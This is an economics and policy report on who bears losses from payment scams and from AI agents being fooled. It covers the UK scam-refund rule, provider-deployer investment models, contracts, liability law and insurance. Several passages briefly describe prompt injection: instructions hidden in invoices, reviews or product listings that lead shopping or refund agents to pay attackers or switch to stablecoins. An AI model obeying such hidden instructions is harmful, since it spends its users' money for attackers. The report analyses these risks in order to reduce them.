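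Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so if a customer sends £10,000 to a fake builder, each loses about £5,000. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough, unless she was vulnerable to the scam. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

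The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned an outside study of the first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). It draws on surveys, interviews and data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers.

### What the banks did

Most of the firms improved their monitoring of payments and their profiles of risky customers. Many wrote more specific warnings, held back suspicious payments or set up specialist teams. Some of these teams call customers in the middle of a scam to talk them out of paying. On the receiving side, firms focused on finding "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and pass on stolen money.

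The firms whose liability changed most also made the biggest changes. Firms outside the voluntary code often described new investment. At one of them, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls, and the firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were around 50% below its forecast. Firms that had been refunding customers for years mostly described refinements to what they already did, but they also had a new reason to look for criminals among their own account holders.

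Frontier Economics estimated the rule's extra cost at £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detecting and preventing fraud. The estimates are rough because firms struggled to separate spending caused by the rule from spending they had already planned.

From October 2023 the regulator had also tried to embarrass the largest banks by publishing how much fraud they suffered and how much they refunded. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with one another but said the figures were not a main reason for investing, and there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. A published ranking of agent platforms may likewise do little to raise the platforms' share of the losses if few customers leave the worst ones.

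A firm's wealth did not seem to determine whether it responded. Large banks generally called the costs significant but manageable, and still made improvements. For most firms, annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, although for one they rose by 2.6%. However, the firms whose liability rose most also tended to be smaller, so the data cannot separate the effect of greater liability from that of being less able to afford losses.

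### How much fraud fell

| Transfers through Faster Payments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of all scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded includes scams that the rule doesn't cover. Banks refunded 88% of covered losses in the first 18 months (PSR, 2026).

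Banks paid out about the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. At the old refund rate of 54%, preventing £73 million of fraud would have saved them about £39 million, roughly what they spent to prevent it. At the new rate of 65%, it saved them about £47 million, more than the highest estimate of that spending. Prevention had been a marginal investment for the banks as a group and became a worthwhile one, as the loss-share argument predicts.

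Losses fell by more than the $16 million example would suggest. On that loss curve, raising a firm's share from 54% to 65% cuts losses by only about 9%. The new liability for receiving firms may explain part of the difference. They went from paying almost none of each refund to paying half, and they could close accounts that the sending firm could not see into.

The pattern across firms also supports the argument. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest reduction was 23%, and some firms had none. Part of this contrast would probably appear without any rule, because a firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would tend to do better afterwards, and firms with poor controls had more easy improvements left to make.

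The PSR has attributed the drop in scams to the rule. Frontier Economics called the rule a key driver but said nobody could measure its exact effect, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Banks had also been extending a service that checks whether the payee's name matches the account, which may explain part of the drop. But scams might have increased without the rule, in which case the £73 million understates its effect.

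### Careless customers and false claims

Refunds could make people less careful, or tempt them to invent scams. There is little sign of either so far. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% after confirming that the claim was false.

These figures probably understate both problems. Banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to enforce even when they thought a customer had been reckless. A few suspected that false claims had risen but could not prove it.

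Another reason customers had not become careless is that few knew they could get a refund. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed. Only half of scam victims asked for their money back. Carelessness could therefore increase as more people learn about the rule. An agent platform that advertises a refund guarantee could not rely on customers being unaware of it.

### Fraud outside the British rule

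Losses from scam payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought criminals were moving to payments outside the rule.

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. But that growth began well before the rule, and cryptocurrency scams were becoming more common anyway. Many of these payments are already in the data behind the £73 million fall, so subtracting them from that fall would count them twice.

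How much criminals moved abroad determines whether the policy was worth its cost. The estimates below are in millions of pounds a year.

| Item | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | +73 |
| Likely fall in scams that take longer to report | +18 |
| Extra cost to payment firms | −44 to −56 |
| Rise in scams abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

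If the rule caused none of the rise in scams abroad, the net benefit would be £35 million to £47 million. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

In the first half of 2026, UK losses from authorised push payment fraud rose 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 2%. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports these figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

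UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Many claims in 2025 could therefore have come from scams that predated the rule. Those scams are a weaker explanation for the losses in 2026, when they would have been at least 15 months old. According to the PSR, banks closed 6% fewer refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. This suggests that the extra losses came more from larger scams or payments outside the rule than from a surge in ordinary covered scams. The PSR planned to start a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026.

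### Displacement in American crime reports

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore argues that criminals in the United States have been making the same kind of move. He divided the losses that people reported to the FBI into those that banks and other intermediaries usually cover, such as losses from stolen cards, and those they usually don't, such as losses from fake investments and invoices.

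| Who usually pays | Losses reported for 2021 | Losses reported for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other intermediaries | $915 million | $628 million |
| Victims | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion |

The gap between the two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone whose bank has refunded a stolen-card payment has little reason to contact the FBI. Reported losses from card and cheque fraud in 2023 were $174 million. If the Federal Reserve's rate of 17.6 basis points applied to all $4.7 trillion of debit-card spending, debit-card fraud alone would have been about $8 billion.

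The change over time is better evidence, because people's reporting habits probably did not change much in two years. Losses that banks usually cover fell by 31%, while losses that victims usually bear rose by 72%. This fits Moore's argument, but criminals may also have turned to fake investments because cryptocurrency made these scams easier to run and increased victims' losses.

Better protection sometimes reduces crime instead of pushing it elsewhere. *Information Security Economics* describes Ayres and Levitt's 1997 study of Lojack, a system that helps recover stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply, because trading in stolen cars had become too dangerous. The transmitter is hidden, so thieves could not pick out the cars without one. Scammers, by contrast, can easily tell whether they are asking for a payment within Britain or abroad.

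### Who controls the weak point

The cash-machine rule made American banks bear the loss, and they could fix nearly everything that went wrong because they ran the machines, issued the PINs and employed the staff who might steal those PINs. With chip cards, the issuer supplied the card and the shop supplied the terminal. The card networks therefore charged the loss to whichever side had failed to upgrade, and anyone could check whether a terminal read chips.

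British banks have less control over scams. They can delay a payment or close a mule account, but they can't remove the advertisement or message that deceived the customer. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports UK Finance's finding that two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms. Frontier Economics attributed only 30% of scams by value to online platforms, and another 31% to calls and texts. UK Finance wants stronger obligations on technology and telecoms companies. Its members would save money if those companies had to pay, but the banks are right that a platform such as Meta can act against a scam before anyone sends money.

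With AI agents, the party that pays for a loss can have even less control over its cause. A bank can hold a payment caused by an instruction hidden in an invoice, but it never sees the invoice. If a rule made banks refund every such loss, more of them would probably delay or refuse agents' payments, as some large American banks already do. That would reduce losses without making the agents any harder to fool.

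A rule that made the platform liable for losses would be closer to the American cash-machine rule, since the platform runs the agent, sets its limits and keeps the records. Like the chip-card rule, it could also make the platform pay whenever it cannot produce the user's signed approval. Such an approval is as easy to check as a chip terminal, but robustness is harder to check because it is a failure rate that changes as attackers learn. A platform could meet the rule by getting users to approve misleading offers, much as British banks bought security modules to win disputes with customers.

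Attackers may also find it easier to get around a rule that covers only some payments when they target an agent instead of a person. A scammer has to persuade a person to send money abroad, and the request may make her suspicious. With an agent, an attacker can use a hidden instruction to direct it to pay in stablecoins instead of by card. A platform that is liable only for card purchases has little reason to block that switch, unless it has already decided not to let the agent hold stablecoins.

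## Does the model provider or the deployer have more reason to invest?

The deployer usually has more to lose when an attacker fools its agent. But the model provider can often prevent the loss more cheaply, because one round of training protects every deployer that uses the model. The provider's decision to do this training depends largely on whether anyone pays for it.

### Who can do what

Only the provider can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers, while the deployer sets the agent's access, spending limits and approvals. For example, ConductAtlas (2026) describes a card that the broker Robinhood offers for AI agents, with a default limit of $100 a month for each AI provider. Such a limit caps losses even if the model is easy to fool, but it also prevents the agent from making larger payments, such as rent. A deployer that wants a more useful agent therefore needs a model that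 is harder to fool.

The two kinds of protection partly replace each other. If the refund agent's model stops acting on fake approval notices, the shop needs fewer staff to check refunds. This gives each firm some reason to wait for the other to act.

### Tsoy's model of a provider and its deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing firms. The firms act in this order:

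1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A deployer's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety investment and k is the deployer's. The part of the cost that training cannot remove is a, the part it can reduce is b, and β measures how quickly that part shrinks. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the deployer's own task. The model has some safety to begin with, so n starts at 1.

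If A is the profit a deployer loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ is the price of a unit of its own safety training, it does best to bring the total, k + n^ρ, up to

(βAb/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Tsoy points out that this cost curve is one of Gordon and Loeb's. With β = 1, Ab = $16 million and λ = $1 million, it gives the $16 million example from earlier. The deployer wants four units of protection. The model comes with one, so the deployer buys three and accepts $4 million of losses. If the provider's training raises the model's contribution to two units, the deployer buys only two, which saves it $1 million but leaves its agent no safer.

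### What the provider earns from safety

In this model, the provider profits from safety only through the fees it charges. Suppose it has six such deployers, its own training also costs $1 million a unit, and ρ is one half, so four units of its training are worth two to a deployer. When they bargain, the provider gets half of whatever its training saves them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Provider's spending ($m) | Protection from the model (units) | Spending by all six deployers ($m) | Total spending ($m) | Extra fees to the provider ($m) |
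|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 18 | 18.00 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 15 | 16.25 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 6 | 14.00 | 6.0 |

The provider spends $1.25 million on training, which maximises its profit. Spending $8 million would save the deployers $12 million, but the provider would collect only $6 million of that in fees. The deployers could together pay the provider to do the extra training and still be better off. They don't, because each deployer bargains separately, after the provider has spent the money.

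Every row of the table leaves each deployer with four units of protection, so the provider's underinvestment in these examples wastes money without making the agents less safe. With more than 16 deployers of this size, however, the provider's training alone supplies more than four units, and the deployers stop buying their own protection. With 128 deployers, the provider spends $63 million and each deployer's losses fall to $2 million. If the provider spends too little, the deployers no longer make up the shortfall, and the agents are less safe. This case may be more realistic for the largest providers.

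The provider has less reason to invest in safety if it charges per token instead of by subscription. A subscription fee doesn't affect how much a deployer produces, but a token fee raises the cost of every sale and helps the deployer's rivals. If the six deployers' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each dollar of token fees costs a deployer about $1.19. The provider can therefore collect less for the same saving, and its safety spending falls from $1.25 million to about $0.6 million.

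Deployers with strong bargaining power can have the same effect. If they bargained the provider's share of the savings down from a half to a quarter, the provider would spend nothing on further safety.

### Competition among deployers

Competition generally makes deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the combined profits of the provider and deployers. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which benefits that deployer much more than the industry as a whole. With five deployers and moderately similar products, each deployer wants about 53% more protection than would maximise combined profits.

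That is too much for the firms' owners but not necessarily for everyone, because lower costs also mean lower prices for customers. When we include this benefit, the same five deployers buy about 3% too little protection. If their products are more alike (0.8 on the scale), they buy about 9% too much. Adding more deployers can also reduce safety, since each one then sells less and gains less from lowering its costs.

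Competition among deployers pushes the provider's spending up, because deployers that want to beat their rivals will pay more for a safe model than it is worth to the industry as a whole. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

### Losses that never reach a deployer

A safety failure affects decisions in this model only if it costs a deployer money, such as through fines or lost reputation. If the six deployers bear only a sixteenth of the losses their agents cause, they buy no protection, as in the earlier loss-share example. The provider then spends only about $0.3 million, and the loss rises to about $14 million per deployer. The provider can't charge a deployer for preventing losses that fall on someone else. An agent platform that leaves shoppers and merchants to bear the losses from bad purchases therefore also weakens the provider's incentive to invest.

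In an appendix, Tsoy also accounts for direct harm to consumers. Safer models are cheaper to use, so firms use them more, and any harm that training cannot remove grows with use. Counting consumer harm can therefore lower the best level of safety spending, but raises it when training can prevent most of the harm.

The model assumes that the deployers are alike and that none of them can use the AI to drive the others out of business. It covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also doesn't include attackers who adapt, so it applies better to agent error than to prompt injection.

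### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

The table applies Tsoy's results on regulation to the six deployers, assuming they bear all their losses and the regulator can enforce its rules perfectly.

| Policy | Protection (units) | Loss per deployer ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deployers must reach 3 units | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Deployers must reach 5 units | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| The provider's model must supply 3 units | 4.0 | 4.0 |
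| Fines that double a deployer's cost per accident | 5.7 | 2.8, before fines |
| A subsidy for half of deployers' safety spending | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| A subsidy for half of the provider's safety spending | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A standard that requires less than deployers already do has no effect. A standard for the provider's model makes protection cheaper, because the provider trains once for everyone, but it makes the agents safer only if it requires more than the four units deployers want anyway. Subsidising the provider has a similar effect. In this example, a 50% subsidy leads the provider to spend the efficient $8 million and costs taxpayers $4 million.

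Standards and fines that raise protection above four units also reduce the firms' profits. If they are too strict, deployers may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this but need public money.

In the same model, moving an existing liability from deployers to the provider changes only the fee, which the provider raises to cover its new costs. But if the provider had to pay for losses that now fall on shoppers, the two firms together would have more to lose. They would spend more on safety as long as training could prevent most of those losses. Otherwise, the extra cost might mainly shrink the business and leave less reason to invest in it.

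### When a weak safety rule backfires

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that weak standards can backfire. In their model, a provider and a deployer first agree how to split the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The provider then makes the model safer, and the deployer adds further safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

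In their simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and the two companies split it equally. The provider brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.4, the provider can stop spending, because the deployer has to reach 0.4 by itself and still makes a small profit. The provider's profit then rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

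Regulating both firms avoids the problem. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without regulation, each firm would like the other to do more but can't rely on a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI firms ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement between the two models to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The decisive assumption seems to be how a deployer responds to a worse model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so if the provider does less, the final product is less safe and the provider loses revenue. A legal minimum removes that penalty by forcing the deployer to fill the gap. Tsoy's deployers already fill the gap,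 up to the total safety they want, so a minimum below that total gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. The timing of the bargaining also matters, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training the model and gets a lower fee if it has done less, whereas Laufer and colleagues fix the split beforehand.

Some deployers probably adjust their safeguards to the model they run, while others don't. A large platform can measure how often its agent fails and add checks until it is satisfied with the rate. A small shop may leave its refund agent on the default settings whichever model it runs. If most deployers behave like the small shop, a weak rule aimed only at deployers is more likely to backfire.

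### Free riding and the shared model

Neither paper allows for a provider that bears some losses itself but receives no payment for preventing the rest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, studies that situation for computer systems in general. The result depends on how people's efforts combine:

- Total effort: several people build one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of their work.
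- Weakest link: each person builds a section, and the attacker comes over the lowest one.
- Best shot: each person builds a separate wall, and only the highest one matters.

When protection depends on the parties' total effort, the party that gains the most per dollar spent does all the work and the others free ride. Suppose the $16 million exposure would cost the deployer $12 million and the provider, through its reputation, $4 million. A unit of protection costs the deployer $1 million and the provider $0.5 million. The deployer has the higher ratio of benefit to cost (12 against 8), so it spends about $2.5 million and the provider spends nothing. Protection and losses together cost $7.1 million. If the provider did all the work and spent the amount that minimized their combined cost, the total would be $5.2 million.

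The result is the same if robustness depends on the highest effort by any one party (the "best shot" case), but if it depends on the lowest (the "weakest link" case), the party with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone. In the example, the provider would then stop at about 1.8 units, and the deployer would match that because any more would be wasted.

Defending a shared model is closest to the best-shot or total-effort case. One provider's training protects every deployer, and a deployer's payment check can still stop an attack that gets past the model. But the weakest-link case describes some attacks better. If an agent can pay through two routes and only one has a spending cap, the attacker will use the other. A careless deployer may also let an attacker practise on its agent until an attack works, and the attacker can then try it on everyone else who uses the model.

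The provider also gains from moving first, because it trains the model before deployers decide on their own protection. Suppose each firm now bears half of the $16 million. If they acted at the same time, the provider would buy three units and the deployer none, since the provider's costs are lower. But if the provider moves first and buys nothing, the deployer will buy about 1.8 units. The provider's costs then fall from $3.5 million to $2.8 million, while the total loss rises from $4 million to $5.7 million. Varian proves that in the total-effort case, moving in sequence never makes a system more reliable and can make it less so.

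When robustness depends on the parties' total effort, Varian proposes that the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost should pay for everyone else's losses. That would often be the provider for weaknesses in the model and the deployer for a missing spending limit. When robustness depends on the weakest link, this isn't enough, because both parties have to make an effort. A court would then need a negligence rule that sets a standard of care for each.

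### What providers' contracts say

Contracts mostly assign the losses to the deployer. In its May 2025 agreement for business customers, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation but otherwise supplies them "as is". The customer alone is responsible for how it uses the output. If a third party sues over an application that the customer built, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. Except in cases such as gross negligence, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

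Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar limit of 12 months' fees, which applies even to negligence, as far as the law allows. They also leave the customer to decide where a person should review the model's output. According to ConductAtlas, the model provider Cohere also uses a 12-month limit.

Suppose a shop pays $500 a month for the model behind its refund agent, and an attacker tricks the agent into paying out $100,000. The shop could normally recover at most $6,000 of that from the provider. It may well recover nothing, because a provider that never promised that the model would resist every prompt injection has probably not broken the contract.

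OpenAI and Anthropic both agree to cover customers against certain claims that the service infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to those claims. Their standard terms don't extend this cover to stolen refunds or bad purchases.

People who use a provider's own agents are in much the same position as deployers. In June 2026, ConductAtlas found that no company offering agent payments had published terms on who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or falls for a scam. OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November now make users responsible for what its "dots" agents do, including purchases, and require them to set suitable limits and review the agents' actions.

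### Why large buyers get better terms

A large buyer can negotiate, while a small one generally has to accept the published terms. Anthropic's terms, for example, allow negotiated changes if both sides sign them. Suppose a clause that makes the provider pay half the losses from hijackings costs $50,000 in legal fees to negotiate. A retailer that expects to lose $2 million a year would save $1 million, so the clause is worth the fees. A shop that expects to lose $10,000 would save only $5,000. The provider also has little reason to write a special contract for a customer that pays it $6,000 a year, and would lose little if that customer left.

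OpenAI's (2026) terms for merchants that send it product listings cap its total liability to a merchant at $1,000. The merchant must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim related to the content the merchant supplied, which can include customer reviews. If an instruction hidden in one of those reviews misleads a shopping agent, the merchant could end up paying.

Individual users have even less leverage. ConductAtlas describes a hypothetical shopping agent that overcharges 500,000 people by $2 each. The losses total $1 million, but if the terms require individual arbitration and rule out class actions, each person would have to bring a separate case over $2.

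Large buyers' contracts could still help small buyers. If a few big retailers made the provider pay for hijackings, the provider would have a reason to retrain the model that everyone uses. But it might instead build a special filter for those retailers, or raise their fees to cover the expected losses and change nothing else, as Tsoy's model predicts when the two sides merely divide an existing liability.

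A firm that is both model provider and agent platform, as OpenAI is, doesn't have to negotiate with another company over who pays for training. It can choose the cheapest mix of a better model, tighter limits and more approvals. But it still has little financial reason to prevent the losses that its terms leave with users, except to keep them as customers.

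## Would liability, insurance or guarantees make agents more robust?

The standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic leave most losses with their customers, and agent platforms pass many of those losses on to shoppers and merchants. Courts, legislatures or the firms themselves could shift some of the losses back. This would make agents harder to fool only if someone who can reduce the risk had to bear a larger share of the losses. It would also have drawbacks, such as lawsuits, idle capital and useful agents that are never launched.

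### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. American courts often decide this by weighing the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Strict liability and negligence can lead a firm to buy the same protection. In the $16 million example, a strictly liable firm spends $3 million on protection and pays $4 million in damages. Under negligence, if a court regards $3 million as enough, the firm spends that and owes nothing, and its victims bear the $4 million in losses.

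Which agents are worth running for a firm depends on the liability rule. A strictly liable firm would not use the agent from the earlier example, which earns the firm $5 million and benefits nobody else. Under negligence, the firm gains $2 million by using it, while the victims lose $4 million. Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), writing about accidents in general, that a negligence rule can make firms careful but doesn't stop them from doing too much of something that is harmful even when done carefully.

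A court can also misjudge how much care is enough. If it accepts $1 million of protection, the firm stops there and others bear $8 million of losses. If it demands $6 million, the firm complies, because its best alternative is to spend $3 million on protection and pay $4 million in damages. Protection and losses then total about $8.3 million, compared with $7 million under that alternative.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

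In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. That usually means whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply should pay for it.

Suppose instructions hidden in product listings cost shoppers $10 million a year. Agent platforms could halve the loss for $1 million by changing how their agents read listings. Banks could halve it for $3 million by holding suspicious orders. Shoppers could halve it by checking every order, but their time would be worth $20 million. If the platforms are liable, protection and the remaining losses total $6 million. If the banks are liable, the total is $8 million. If the shoppers bear the loss, checking isn't worth their time, so they lose the full $10 million.

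Calabresi later suggested, with Jon Hirschoff, that a court should ask which party is best placed to compare these costs and act on the result. This suits AI agents because the court only has to choose who should work out how much protection a shopping agent needs. That party will often be the platform, which sets the agent's limits and keeps its records. For a weakness that only retraining can fix, it would be the model provider.

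### Air Canada and its chatbot

An early ruling held a deployer responsible for what its AI told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after the trip.

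In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

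The Air Canada ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to a shop whose refund agent makes a false promise. It applies less well to a shopping agent, because that agent acts for the user, whereas Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline. The platform's terms may also make the user responsible for what the shopping agent does.

Small claims also do little to raise a firm's loss share, because few people bring them. If a chatbot's misleading answers cost 50 customers C$650 each and one of them wins C$812 in a claim, the firm pays 2.5% of the losses. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from the year before.

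### Product liability for model providers

Product liability law could make a model provider liable to victims who have no contract with it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this could include the provider of an agent's model. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a missing security update, and it can't use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

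The directive leaves a large gap for payments because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. A user whose agent sends $500 to an attacker therefore probably has no claim, though she might have one if the agent deleted her family photographs. American courts generally exclude purely financial losses from product liability too.

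Payments may still become safer. If a provider trains its model to ignore hidden instructions to delete files, the model will probably also get better at ignoring hidden instructions to buy things. But the provider would decide how much to spend on that training without counting the losses from bad purchases.

The case for letting contracts decide who bears losses is strongest between firms that can bargain. In Tsoy's model, moving an existing liability from deployers to the provider changes only the provider's fee. A retailer and a model provider can agree on who pays for hijackings, and they know more about the agent than a court does, but the shopper who loses $2 to a misleading listing has no part in that agreement.

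### Slow adoption, careless users and missing defendants

Strict liability can also stop firms from launching agents that are worth having. Suppose the agent that earns its firm $5 million also saves shoppers $4 million worth of time. The total benefit of $9 million exceeds the $7 million cost of protection and losses, but the firm would lose $2 million, so it doesn't launch the agent. To break even, it would have to charge shoppers for some of the time they save, which is difficult if rival services are free.

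Uncovered losses also slow adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of errors it might make. Making deployers liable could therefore reduce the number of agents on offer while making customers more willing to use them.

Users who expect a full refund may stop reading the approval screen. British banks have seen little sign of this since they had to start refunding scam victims, although few customers knew about the rule. A court can reduce a careless user's award, or a law can make the user bear the first $50 of a loss. This gives users some reason to read the screen but barely changes the platform's share of a $500 loss.

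Thinly funded firms are a harder problem because they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Victims also have to find out whose agent caused the harm before anyone can pay. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and every company says its agents followed the rules.

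Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. A contract or payment would have legal force only if it carried the company's digital certificate. Victims could then trace a purchase to the company and claim against its assets. This would help where victims can now trace only a quarter of their losses to a platform. But a company holding $2,000 can't pay for a $100,000 theft, so the scheme would also need to require minimum assets or insurance.

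### Insurers are excluding losses from AI

Insurance cannot do much to make agents more robust until the insured firm is liable for losses. A platform that owes shoppers nothing for bad purchases has no reason to insure against them.

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 came from "silent" cover. These are older policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, that don't mention agents but might still have to pay for their failures. Insurers have not charged for this risk. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had mature arrangements for governing agents.

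Many insurers are now removing AI risks from their standard coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording drafted by the Insurance Services Office. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own exclusions. A few specialists sell separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but these policies are expensive and often narrow.

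An insurance exclusion puts the loss back on the deployer, which gives the deployer a reason to protect its agent if it can afford to cover the loss. If it can't, the exclusion only removes one way of compensating its victims.

Trout and colleagues propose pricing a policy by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability and by how much the agent is used. The insurer would then adjust for the agent's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once, and add a profit. Because nobody has years of claims to learn from, Trout and colleagues suggest using tests of the agent to estimate the probability of a loss, and simulated attacks to estimate the largest plausible loss.

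Suppose a customer who tricks a shop's refund agent costs the shop $200,000 before anyone notices, and tests suggest that this happens once in 10 million conversations. With 2 million conversations a year, the expected annual loss is $40,000. The insurer adds 50% because the agent has no daily cap on refunds, then raises that total by 10% for simultaneous claims. It keeps 20% of the premium as profit, so the premium is $82,500. With a cap it would be $55,000, so the shop should install one if it costs less than $27,500 a year.

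### Moral hazard and deductibles

Without such discounts, insurance can make agents less robust through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else covers the loss. The table applies different insurance contracts to the $16 million example, assuming the firm would bear every loss without insurance.

| Contract | Share the firm acts on | Spending ($m) | Remaining loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
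| No insurance | 100% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Full cover, fixed premium | 0% | 0 | 16.0 |
| Insurer pays 75% of each loss, fixed premium | 25% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Insurer pays 75% and passes on half of its savings as discounts | 62.5% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Full cover, premium falls with the expected loss | 100% | 3.0 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the firm never pays for a loss directly, yet it protects its agent as well as an uninsured firm does. This requires the insurer to see the protection and know what it is worth, which is difficult when a new attack can raise the agent's failure rate within a week.

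A deductible is the part of each loss that the client pays before the insurer pays anything. It works well for small losses but poorly for big ones. With a $250 deductible, the client pays a quarter of a $1,000 loss but only 0.025% of a $1 million theft.

### When insurers improve safety

Trout and colleagues give several examples of insurers making a dangerous activity safer. In the 1970s, American anaesthetists faced rising premiums. Their professional society and insurers began studying confidential claims files together to learn what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, but monitoring equipment also improved in that period, so the insurers were responsible for only part of the decline.

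The evidence from cyber insurance is more mixed. Insurers that offer security help tend to pay out a smaller share of their premiums in claims. The gap in that share between the best and worst quarters of the market widened from 53 to 74 percentage points as ransomware attacks surged in 2020. Trout and colleagues think this partly reflects better prevention, but an insurer can also keep claims low by choosing careful clients, without making anyone safer. In a German survey, insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Here too, careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurance has reduced harm much, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom.

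An insurer can reduce what it pays in claims by fighting them as well as by preventing accidents. Suppose it expects $1 million of claims against a platform. Spending $100,000 on a safety engineer would prevent $200,000 of those claims, while spending it on lawyers would defeat $300,000. If the insurer has to choose, it hires the lawyers, although the engineer would do more for the victims. British banks similarly bought security modules to win disputes with customers.

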